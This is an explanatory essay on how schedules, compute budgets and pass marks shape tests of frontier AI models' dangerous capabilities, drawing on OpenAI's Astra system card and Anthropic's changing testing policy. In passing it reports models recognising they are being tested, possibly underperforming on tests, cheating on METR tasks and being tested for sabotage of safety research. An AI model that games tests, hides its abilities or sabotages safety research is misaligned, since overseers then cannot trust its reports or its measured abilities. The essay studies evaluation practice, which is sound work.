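# How Deadlines, Budgets and Convenience Shape Tests of Dangerous AI Capabilities

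## What these tests decide and where convenience enters

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable severe harm, regardless of what it does in ordinary use. The main concerns are biological and chemical weapons, serious cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Developers run these tests on their most powerful models before release, often with help from outside organisations. The results help developers decide whether to release a model and how strong its safeguards should be.

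For every such test, someone has to choose the end date, the amount of computing the model may use, the length of the longest task and the score that counts as alarming. Ideally these limits would match the danger, so that if an attacker could spend a month, the test would allow a month's worth of effort. In practice, a launch date, a computing budget or the wish for a neat comparison with last year's model may determine them instead. A verdict that a model is safe enough to release can then depend partly on where these limits were set.

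### Who runs the tests and what a result sets off

Developers do most of the testing themselves, under safety policies that they write and publish. These policies name capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of these policies against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They looked for a rule that if a measure of risk reaches a set level, protections must reach a matching level, and that development or deployment pauses if they cannot. Most of the policies instead use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", even for steps as large as a pause, and the median score was 18%. The policies have still begun to carry legal weight. Under California's SB-53, a large developer that violates its own safety policy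 faces fines of up to $1 million.

Several outside organizations also test models. METR, a nonprofit, measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own. It accepts no payment for this, though developers have given it model access and free usage. Apollo Research tests for deception and scheming, and SecureBio tests for biological risk. The UK government tests models through its AI Security Institute, and the US government does so through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Department of Commerce.

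Outside evaluators depend on the developer for access to an unreleased model, and that access comes with terms. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. Political pressure can also limit access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relayed a report that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to show new models to the British institute before release, but had since dropped the request.

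Test results can lead a company to restrict work on a model, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after a few days of internal tests, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. By 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), further tests had convinced the company that Astra did meet the threshold, and it had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards.

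Two days later, OpenAI released the model with a system card, the developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group had made a recommendation, and the company's leadership had judged the safeguards sufficient. Crossing the threshold made the release slower and more expensive but did not prevent it.

### One test from start to finish

Astra's system card also covers biology, and one of its tests is simple enough to follow all the way through.

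Testing begins with a threat model, an account of who might do what harm and what stands in their way. Threat models are educated guesses. Google DeepMind called its own estimates of harm in the threat modelling for Gemini 3 Pro "highly uncertain" because it lacked historical data. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the "High" threshold for biology concerns novices trying to create known threats. OpenAI hypothesizes that a lack of laboratory skill holds these novices back, especially a lack of the unwritten know-how needed to fix an experiment that has gone wrong.

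The tasks follow from that hypothesis. SecureBio supplied 322 questions, each describing a laboratory problem in virology, sometimes with an image, and offering four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. Using questions is already a choice about task length, since each question is much smaller than the laboratory project it stands in for. For longer work, evaluators often report a time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. They measure that length by how long the task takes a skilled human.

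Testers must next decide how much elicitation to do, which means using prompts, tools, fine-tuning and repeated attempts to get a model's best performance. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the leading developers' industry body, recommends that testers match what the relevant attackers could realistically achieve with their resources. Testers must also choose a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during development, which may differ from the public version. SecureBio, which ran its own tests on Astra, had a pre-release checkpoint and a "helpful-only" one that does not refuse dangerous requests.

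The testers then run the model, and most of the numerical limits apply at this stage. The cyber and AI-research tests in the same card show these limits more clearly than the virology questions do. On one exploit-writing benchmark, OpenAI gave Astra five attempts at each flaw and pooled the progress. On another, it set no time limit but did set a token budget, the maximum number of tokens (word fragments) a model may process on a task before the run stops. In a third test, the model has to improve a smaller AI model on a single graphics processor. The original version allowed ten hours, and OpenAI's "Lite" version allows five.

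All the runs take place within the testing window, the period before a model's release when an evaluator has access to it. According to the Frontier Model Forum, automated comparisons with earlier models take days. Tests of whether a model removes a specific obstacle to causing harm take from a few days to a couple of weeks, and longer if something worrying turns up.

Scoring requires judgment about how to count refusals. Astra got 55.78% on the virology questions, but it refused to answer some of them. Because a model may refuse a question it could answer, OpenAI computed a second score that counts refusals as correct, which was 63.11%. The adjustment doesn't change the outcome of this test, but it does change the outcome of a 60-question test of tacit knowledge. There, Astra's raw score of 63.33% is below the 80% that OpenAI treats as significant, and its adjusted score of 90% is above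 it.

That 80% is a pass mark, the test score treated as a sign that a model may have reached a capability threshold. A developer hoping for a quick launch would rather see the model score below it. Pass marks are usually based on a human baseline, a measurement of how long skilled people take on a task or how well they do it. For the virology questions, SecureBio had tested 36 experts, who averaged 22.1%; the expert at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%. OpenAI rounded this to 31% and used it as an estimate for the 80th percentile. Using the experts' average instead would have made the pass mark about nine points lower.

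Finally, someone has to judge the test results together. Astra exceeded three of the four pass marks for the High threshold, and OpenAI treated the model as High as a precaution. Because the card contains no formula for combining the results, OpenAI could also have argued that the fourth test, on errors in published laboratory protocols, showed that an obstacle remained.

### What a failed test proves

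OpenAI reached the opposite conclusion about the more dangerous Critical level in biology. Astra scored below the pass mark on all four tests of biological design now in use, so OpenAI decided it did not need to treat the model as Critical. This is a rule-out claim, meaning a conclusion, based on failed tests, that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

Testers observe that the model failed at these tasks, with these tools, within this budget and this time. To conclude that the model cannot do them, they must also assume that more budget, more time or better tools would not have changed the result. OpenAI acknowledges this limit in its card, which describes evaluations as "a lower bound on potential capabilities" and lists longer runs and further fine-tuning among the things that could bring out more.

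The premise can fail badly. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, exploited only 5% of a common type of software flaw. Another team gave the same model better tools and a better procedure, and it exploited 71% of the flaws with one attempt at each and all of them with several attempts.

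How long a test runs matters as much as the tools the model has. In one of OpenAI's expert-supervised tests, Astra tried to break into a widely used web browser without human guidance. It took 29 hours to produce its first working exploit, and the experts then noticed that their copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. If OpenAI had stopped the run after a day, it would have recorded no working exploit.

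Barnett and Thiergart think no amount of testing effort is enough, because there is no principled way to tell whether testers have brought out the best a model can do. They think evaluations can establish that a model has a capability but never that it lacks one. The Frontier Model Forum's standard requires only as much effort as a realistic attacker would make. Barnett and Thiergart agree that, for misuse, only capabilities that people can elicit matter, but they doubt that today's testers outdo serious attackers. When an AI system acts on its own, there is no attacker whose budget could limit the effort testers need to make.

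The Frontier Model Forum's standard seems workable for misuse, but it depends on how well testers apply it. A limit of ten million tokens, for example, is arbitrary unless someone has worked out that the attackers in the threat model could not afford more. Even a well-founded limit becomes outdated, as the Forum points out, because users find better prompts and tools in the months after a launch.

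There is a way to put figures on the value of a failed test. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works it out for tests that try to provoke harmful output, and the same reasoning carries over to capabilities. Let *q*₁ be the chance that a model with the dangerous capability succeeds on the test, and *q*₀ the chance that a model without it does. A failure then multiplies the odds that the model has the capability by

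(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀).

Suppose nobody solves a task by luck, so that *q*₀ is practically zero. If a capable model would succeed nine times in ten, one failure cuts the odds that the tested model is capable to a tenth of what they were. If the token budget is so small that even a capable model would succeed only twice in ten, one failure cuts those odds only to four-fifths, though both results are recorded as "the model failed".

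More attempts help because each independent failure lowers the odds further, but how much they help depends on how rare the event is. Kaur considers a benchmark of 520 prompts that produces no harmful answers. This result cuts the odds that the model gives harmful answers 1% of the time, rather than 0.5%, almost fourteenfold. If the rates compared are 0.1% and 0.05%, the odds fall only to 0.77 of their previous value. The calculation also assumes that the trials are roughly independent, and runs under a common limit may not be. Ten runs that all hit the same token limit halfway through the task reveal little more about the second half than one run does.

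A test can give a false negative, missing a capability the model has, or a false positive, indicating a capability it lacks. Limits on effort produce mostly false negatives, because stopping a run early can prevent a success but not create one.

False positives tend to come from faults in the tasks or the scoring. Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark of known browser-engine flaws, but OpenAI suspects that the model's training data inflated the result. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled a different published flaw and used that to break in. Cheating can also inflate scores. The technology news site eWeek (2026) reported that METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted as success.

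Hurry mostly produces false negatives, but it can contribute to false positives indirectly if testers skip checking tasks and reading transcripts. It can also distort the human baseline, because experts who get too little time score lower, which lowers any pass mark based on their scores. A false positive leads to unneeded safeguards and perhaps a late launch, while a false negative can put a dangerous model on the market without the protections that the developer's own policy requires.

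### Convenience and its neighbours

Administrative convenience here means choosing a test design for reasons of scheduling, cost, comparability or reporting rather than because of the risk being measured. It need not involve bad faith or carelessness, since any organisation that runs tests has a schedule and a budget.

Commercial pressure is a different motive, though it often leads to the same deadline. A company may shorten a test because a rival is about to launch or because revenue depends on the release. A rough way to tell the two motives apart is to ask whether the reason would also apply in a government laboratory with nothing to sell. Such a laboratory would still need to finish before a quarterly report, but it would not fear losing customers. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges commercial pressure when it recommends separating the people who test from the people who decide, so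 that technical experts can work without being "directly subject to project pressures".

Some tests are limited by a real scarcity of resources. Trials in which novices attempt laboratory work with and without an AI model need participants, laboratories and months of work. The Frontier Model Forum calls such studies "extremely resource intensive" and says they may not be feasible for every model. Whether a limit reflects scarcity or convenience depends on who is paying. A small nonprofit that cannot afford a longer run faces scarcity, but a developer that spends billions on computing and declines the same run has chosen other priorities.

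Comparability is the hardest reason to classify, because it can be scientifically sound or merely convenient. If a developer argues that a new model is safe because it is no more capable than one already on the market, both models must have taken the same test under the same limits, so keeping last year's token budget is good method. Keeping that budget just to make the chart in the system card line up, when the new model could make good use of ten times as many tokens, is a convenience for the report that doesn't help answer the safety question.

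A single choice can have several of these reasons. When OpenAI halved the time limit on its model-improvement test from ten hours to five, it got results sooner and halved the longest time each run could occupy a processor. Astra can still be compared with its predecessor if both had five hours, but comparing it with ten-hour results is harder. OpenAI may have made the change for any of these reasons, or for another.

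Claims about motive therefore need one of three grades for the strength of their evidence. The strongest is a stated reason, where the evaluator says why it set the limit, as the Forum does when it cites cost as grounds for running novice trials only periodically. The second is a documented constraint, where records show the limit but not the motive. The five-hour limit is an example, since the OpenAI card gives the old and new figures without an explanation. The weakest is an inferred link. SecureBio scored a pre-release checkpoint of Astra, and one might guess that the launch date determined which version it got and for how long, but only the order of events would support that guess.

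A claim that evaluators hid a convenient choice needs its own evidence. The halved time limit and the rounded pass mark both appear in a public document, where anyone can object to them. Other choices are harder to see. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, notes that developers' reports sometimes lack human comparisons even where they are highly relevant. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a similar proposal, asks evaluators to disclose whether they tested earlier versions of a model without reporting it, and to give a timeline from the test runs to the release of the results.

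The clearest case of a hidden choice is the US government's voluntary, classified assessment of AI models' hacking abilities, set up by an executive order in June 2026. Developers who take part let the government examine qualifying models for up to 30 days before the first release to trusted partners, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. When the White House finalised the tests in August, an official did not immediately say what metrics the government would use (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026). A month later the framework was still unpublished (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Outsiders cannot see the pass mark,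 so they cannot judge whether convenience shaped it. But the secrecy may have an ordinary security purpose, since a published hacking test would give developers something to train for and attackers a list of what the government worries about.

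## Anthropic's evaluation deadlines, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, has said publicly that its testing schedule interfered with good testing. It set the schedule in 2023, missed a date in 2024, doubled the interval between tests that autumn and replaced the whole arrangement in February 2026. The policy is voluntary, so Anthropic chose all the dates itself. It also wrote down its reasons for most of the changes, so this is one of the few cases where readers don't have to infer the motive.

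### The first schedule

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to test its models for dangerous capabilities every three months and whenever their "effective compute" had grown fourfold, even during training.

Effective compute combines two sources of progress, more computing power and better training methods, into a single measure. Anthropic defined it as roughly the computing power it would have taken to train the model without any improvement in methods. If a new method produces a model as good as one trained the old way with four times the computing power, effective compute has risen fourfold, even though the developer used no more computing power than before. Anthropic planned to track it through measures of performance, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen.

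Anthropic combined the fourfold interval with a safety margin. It aimed to design tests that would raise the alarm at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. In the worst case, a model passes a test just below that one-sixth level. By the next test, its effective compute has grown fourfold, to about two-thirds of the dangerous level. The test now raises the alarm, and effective compute can still grow by about half before the model becomes dangerous. Anthropic wanted this remaining margin so that training could continue during testing.

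The three-month interval had no such calculation behind it. It was meant to catch improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better tools, which can make a model more capable without using enough extra compute to set off the other trigger. That is a good reason to have some time limit, but Anthropic did not explain why it chose three months rather than two or five. It may have done so simply because a quarter is a natural unit for planning, but this is only an inference. Anthropic expected to test more often as models became more dangerous, perhaps at every doubling of effective compute, but the time between tests got longer instead.

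### Three days late

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and published the ways it had fallen short. Anthropic (2026) lists four on its page of policy updates. One concerns a change to the autonomy tests, and the other three concern time and effort. The latest round of tests had finished three days after the three-month interval ended, some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, and in one domain the testers had not designed their tests to establish the sixfold buffer.

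Anthropic defends the delay by saying that its teams used the extra days to improve elicitation and got better tests as a result. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) adds that the results still showed the models to be far enough from the thresholds, and that all the lapses posed minimal risk. The three-day overrun is trivial, but it is of interest because Anthropic would have had to publish the weaker tests to finish on time.

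The missing techniques could have made more difference to the results. Two that Anthropic names are chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step before it answers, and best-of-N sampling, which takes several answers and keeps the best one. If a model solves a task one time in ten, its chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A tester who allowed only one attempt would probably record a failure, even though an attacker who could make ten attempts and recognise a correct solution would probably succeed.

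Anthropic called the risk of "substantial under-elicitation" low. In the online discussion that followed, a member of the company's alignment stress-testing team wrote that under-elicitation had in fact been significant, but that the models were so far below the thresholds that they probably would not have reached them even with better elicitation. This defence is more convincing because it doesn't require the tests to have been good. However, it works only while models are far below the thresholds, and each new generation gets closer.

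Anthropic did not say that the deadline caused these omissions. Chain-of-thought prompting takes little time to set up, so a team could leave it out by oversight as easily as from haste.

The shortfall in the buffer undermines the calculation behind the fourfold interval. Anthropic explained that its methods could not predict a buffer with confidence, so it relied on observation and rough estimates. If the real buffer in that domain was threefold instead of sixfold, a model could pass one test just below *D*/3 and reach 4*D*/3 by the next, well past the dangerous level. Anthropic judged the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving smoothly with scale, but acknowledged that it might need proper predictions later.

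### Six months by the calendar

Version 2.0 of the policy, which Anthropic published with the review, extended the interval to six months "to avoid lower-quality, rushed elicitation". The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the broader reason that the three-month schedule "forced teams to prioritize conducting frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing" and over improving their methods.

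Rushing to finish a round of tests and lacking time to improve them are separate problems. A grace period of a few days would have been enough for the first problem, so the three-day overrun alone would not justify adding three months to the interval. A team that is always running tests never gets time to build better ones, and it needs either a longer interval or more people. Anthropic was also recruiting for the team that assesses capabilities, so it may have intended to do both.

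The new procedure in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) had two stages. Staff would first "routinely" assess whether a model was notably more capable than the last one to go through full testing. A model counted as notably more capable if automated tests in risky domains showed at least a fourfold rise in effective compute, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. Other models needed no further testing unless the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, decided otherwise.

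A model that met either condition received a comprehensive assessment. Testers had to use versions without safety training, along with the tools and fine-tuning that a realistic attacker could afford. They also had to forecast informally how much the results might improve before the next round. Anthropic aimed to finish testing and reach a decision within about a month.

Anthropic counted the six months in calendar time because, according to the policy, it had no metric for the effect of improvements made after training. Calendar time is a convenient proxy, and Anthropic openly acknowledged it as one, but it gives the same weight to six months in which nobody finds anything new as to six months in which someone finds a way to double a model's success rate. The forecasts were meant to cover some of that uncertainty, but Anthropic said that these too were informal estimates on open research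 questions.

The wording set off an argument online. One critic called it weaker than the original, because "routinely" is undefined and a late preliminary assessment would delay everything after it. The critic wanted a plain promise of a comprehensive assessment at least every six months. An Anthropic employee who had worked on the policy replied that it already contained that promise. Another commenter thought the change was meant to set when testing starts instead of when it ends. The old rule seemed to require each round to finish within three months of the previous one, which is hard to plan for without knowing how long a round will take, and this had presumably caused the three-day overrun. The commenter thought the change was reasonable but agreed that it no longer promised full tests every six months.

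The commenter seems to be right on both points. Fixing the start date removes the incentive to cut a round short, which was the fault Anthropic had found in its old schedule, but it sets no firm limit on the end date. If the preliminary assessment happens on time and the testing takes the intended month, about seven months can pass between one set of results and the next, compared with three under the strict reading of the old rule. The critic accepted six months for now, but thought it would become uncomfortable as models came closer to being dangerous. Testing the final version of every model before release would avoid the problem, but it would give developers a launch date to rush for.

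### From testing dates to publication dates

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* and removed its schedule for capability tests. Version 3.0 requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. Each report must give an overall judgment of how dangerous the models are with their safeguards in place, and must include capability tests for each model. The latest text contains neither the fourfold trigger nor the six-month one, and it sets no limit on how old the tests may be.

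Part of the reason is that the quick tests had stopped being informative. In its explanation of the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) said that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly and easily, so those tests no longer support a strong argument that the risk is low, though they don't prove that it is high either. A laboratory trial, which is slower but more informative, took so long that more powerful models were available by the end of it. A short interval therefore leaves time only for tests that have become too easy.

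Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, welcome the Risk Reports, particularly because they cover internal models and explain the decision to proceed. They also point out that Anthropic still judges its own progress and that the policy requires independent review only under narrow conditions. The rewrite dropped the earlier commitment to pause if safeguards fell behind, so the consequences of an alarming result are less certain than they were on paper in 2023. There is still a quarterly deadline, but it now comes from California's SB-53, which requires developers to submit summaries of catastrophic risk. Williams and Freund think the contents of these summaries broadly match those of the Risk Reports.

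The policy also provides for updates between Risk Reports, since a new model can appear just after one is published. Version 3.0 required Anthropic to publish an analysis when it released a model significantly more capable than any in the latest Risk Report. Anthropic had 30 days to publish one for an internal model that posed significant risks beyond those of its public models.

Version 3.3, in May 2026, revised the rules for these off-cycle updates. Anthropic now compares a new public model with every model whose risks it has already analysed in public, including in a system card. Suppose a Risk Report covers one model and a system card then analyses a stronger one. A third model that only slightly exceeds the second needs no update, even if it is far ahead of anything in the Risk Report. This avoids repeating existing analysis, but it relies on the system card having been thorough. For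 internal models, only the risks of misalignment and automated research now trigger an update, so a model that is more dangerous only in biology would not require one.

The 30 days start when Anthropic determines that an internal model poses the extra risk, but there is no deadline for making that determination. There was a similar gap in 2024, when the later steps had a timetable but the first had only the word "routinely".

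The most recent version found, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026 and allows each Risk Report to describe the company's models as they were up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic said it wanted to meet a high standard of thoroughness "without having to incorporate very recent updates" at short notice. The allowance is an administrative convenience, but the reason for it is sensible, because a long document is hard to check while its subject keeps changing. However, a report can be a month out of date on the day it is published.

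Anthropic used the full 30-day allowance for its second report. The 186-page report came out on 14 August, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The blogger thezvi gives its coverage date as 15 July, 30 days earlier, in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The first report had come out with the new policy on 24 February, so the second came ten days before the six-month limit.

The August report also disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers meant to block dangerous requests. Anthropic had not noticed it earlier, as rud.is notes. The gap was a failure of safeguards, not of capability testing, but it lasted longer than the longest permitted interval between reports, and regular reporting helps catch such problems only if someone checks for them.

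### What outside review adds to the delay

Outside review adds more time. According to an appendix to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR began examining the February report's section on automated research on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and delivered its finished review on 27 April. It published the review on 8 May, 73 days after the report. The review applies only to Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, and does not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model that Anthropic had by then.

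A narrower review can go faster. METR's review of a separate report, on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, appeared on 12 March, about a month after Anthropic published the report. Anthropic's policy requires external reviews in some cases, and for these Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days.

Anthropic had based its conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because most of its automated tests of autonomy had become too easy. The most important question asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic was allowed to wait up to six months before its next Risk Report, twice the period the question covered. METR did not list the reporting interval among its disagreements, but it doubted that people can judge the upper limits of a model they have barely used, and it recommended that Anthropic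 state how long the respondents had had access.

METR (2026) would probably have disagreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It agreed in the end, but much of the evidence that persuaded it did not exist when Anthropic published its conclusion. The later evidence included METR's own test results and months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a key field of research. Relying on public use for evidence is risky because a dangerous model would be in public hands during those months.

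The August report had a similar delay. METR's *Updates* page dates its review of the misalignment section to 20 October and its review of the automated-research section to 5 November, 113 days after the date the report describes. Before either date, on 22 September, METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of another new model, Claude Opus 5.5.

### Is a longer interval safer?

Anthropic's case for six months is that fewer, better tests catch more than frequent, hurried ones. A simple model shows when that would be true. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a random moment, that testers run a round every *T* months, and that each round has an independent chance *d* of catching the danger. On average, *T*/2 months pass before the next round. Each round that misses adds another *T* months, and the average number of misses is 1/*d* − 1. The average time for which the danger goes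 undetected is therefore

*T*(1/*d* − ½).

If each hurried quarterly test has a 50% chance of detecting a danger, the danger goes undetected for 4.5 months on average. Testing every six months shortens that delay only if each test has more than an 80% chance of detecting it. If the quarterly tests already have more than a two-thirds chance, even a perfect test every six months takes longer on average to detect the danger. Doubling the interval is therefore worthwhile only if the hurried tests were poor and the extra time makes them much better.

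Anthropic has published no detection rates and no comparison of scores before and after the three extra days, so outsiders cannot tell which side of the line it was on. The lack of chain-of-thought prompting suggests that some early tests were poor. Assuming that test rounds are independent also makes frequent testing look better than it is. If testers leave out the same technique every quarter, they are likely to miss the same capability each time, and their time is then better spent improving the method than running another round.

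A fixed number of months, however, allows more change as progress accelerates. In Anthropic's illustration of what it would mean for AI progress to double in speed, effective compute grows ninefold in a normal year, which means it triples in six months. At double the speed, it would grow 81-fold in a year and ninefold in six months, which is more than the old sixfold buffer. The fourfold trigger in the 2024 policy would have required a test well before the six months were up. The current policy relies instead on Anthropic noticing that a model is "significantly more capable", and it gives no number for that.

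Testing can also follow a model's development instead of the calendar. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks soon after its own, but companies with similar frameworks can still test on different timetables. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI restricted internal work after a few days of worrying cyber results and confirmed the finding within a month. A company that waited for its next scheduled report could have taken much longer. However, a fixed date guarantees a first test, while testing during development depends on someone deciding to run one.

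Like rushed testing, a long gap between tests makes a developer more likely to conclude that a model is safe, because an old, reassuring result stays in place after the model has improved. In 2024 Anthropic had enough margin for either mistake, because by its own account its models were well below the thresholds. The six-month interval between tests was easier to defend then. By February 2026 Anthropic was saying that ruling out its threshold for automated AI research had become "increasingly difficult".

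## How many days outside testers get before a release

Anthropic's own testers took three extra days when they needed them in 2024. Outside testers have less control over their schedule. Their testing starts when the developer hands over the model and ends by its release, and the developer chooses both dates.

Developers and evaluators publish the length of some of these windows, but not in a standard form. The Substack writer miclchen collected those with a definite or approximate length in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. An AI model did the research for the list, which miclchen spot-checked, telling readers to consult the original documents. Figures found only in this list are therefore less certain than those published by a developer or evaluator, though its entry for Claude Opus 4.6 matches Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model.

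*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR has begun to state in some of its summaries how long it had access. It had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026) and, in a summary published three weeks later, reported the same period for Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026).

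| Model and release | Outside tester | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks | miclchen |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Less than a week | Charnock and colleagues |
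| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI (US) | One week | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI (US) | One week | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | miclchen |
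| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | METR |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | METR |

The reported figures mix calendar days and working days, which makes some testing periods look longer than they were. The UK institute's eight days with Opus 4.5 began on a Thursday, so they included only six weekdays. It had three weekdays with Opus 4.6, which came out about ten weeks later. For o3, OpenAI reported 15 days and METR reported three weeks. These may be the same period, since three weeks contain 15 working days.

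The number of days testers have access also doesn't measure how much work they do. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 four weeks before the release and shared preliminary results six days before it. None of the figures include how many people worked on the tests, so a week of testing by ten people counts the same as a week by one.

The sample is small and probably unrepresentative, because many models had outside testing of undisclosed length. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it listed what OpenAI had provided, including the final checkpoint and the model's raw reasoning, but not how long it had access. Google reported only that outside groups had Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks". The missing figures could bias the sample in either direction, because testers who had too little time have a reason to disclose that as a caveat, and developers who allowed a month have a reason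 to publicize it.

Contracts may partly explain why some testing periods are undisclosed. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors. These define "the terms and conditions of this Agreement" as confidential information and require assessors to submit publications to OpenAI for written approval. If an agreement sets the testing period, an assessor would need OpenAI's permission to disclose it. OpenAI has evidently given permission in several cases, and the excerpts show no sign that it has refused any. The article explains the company's approach to payment, security and publication at some length but gives no standard testing period.

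### What testers could not finish

Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. It received one early checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. In preliminary tests Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. Good behaviour in an apparent test shows little about how a model behaves when it believes the situation is real. Apollo thought it could learn little more without substantial further experiments, which it expected would take significant time to develop.

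Apollo and Anthropic agreed on a statement that the testing "should not provide evidence for or against the alignment" of the model. Without that wording, Anthropic could have reported that an outside tester had looked for egregious misalignment and found none. The statement doesn't give the launch date as the reason the testing was inconclusive, but there is a strong inference that it was. Anthropic could have postponed the release until Apollo had built its experiments.

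Apollo was testing the model's alignment, not whether it had a dangerous capability. But the same difficulty affects capability tests if a model performs below its ability when it recognises a test.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reached findings on the same model, Opus 4.6, in three working days. It asked a narrower question, whether the model would sabotage AI safety research inside a simulated AI company, and had a set of tasks on which it could compare the model with two earlier ones. It found no sabotage, but warned that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios and that the model might behave differently in a real one. When shown two conversations, one of them a test, Opus 4.6 picked out the test 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5.

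Apollo found that Opus 4.6 often said it was aware of being tested, while AISI found that it mentioned this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from about 11% for each of the earlier models. Both observations can be right, because the two testers used different scenarios and may have had different checkpoints. With more time, one of them might have run the other's scenarios to check whether they explained the difference.

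A week can be enough if the tests are ready and they reveal a dangerous capability. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, had Opus 4.6 for one week. According to Anthropic, the centre ran hundreds of cyber challenges, measured how much the model helped human specialists and found several previously unknown flaws in real software. More time would not have overturned that last finding, but if CAISI had found no flaws in a week, that would have been much weaker evidence about what the model could do.

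In June 2026, METR wanted a quick upper limit on the abilities of Claude Mythos 5, so it chose 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR (2026) could not establish the limit without more tasks at least as hard as these. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks, based on the trend across earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

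A longer window would have helped METR only if it had used the extra days to build harder tasks. It could also build them between releases if it had the staff and the money. The number of days is therefore only one of the limits on an outside test.

METR relied even more on the developer in its next assessment, of Mythos 5.1. Its main evidence was background trends and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR supplemented this with its own tests, run during the ten business days. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, which uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1 with stricter safeguards, Anthropic then wrote that METR's findings were "consistent with" its own judgment that the risk from automated AI research was low.

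METR's agreement with Anthropic is less reassuring because METR worked largely from Anthropic's data, as it disclosed in its summary. METR's judgment still has value, because a second group of experts can read the same scores and disagree. But METR would not catch a capability that Anthropic's benchmarks had missed unless its own few tests happened to expose it.

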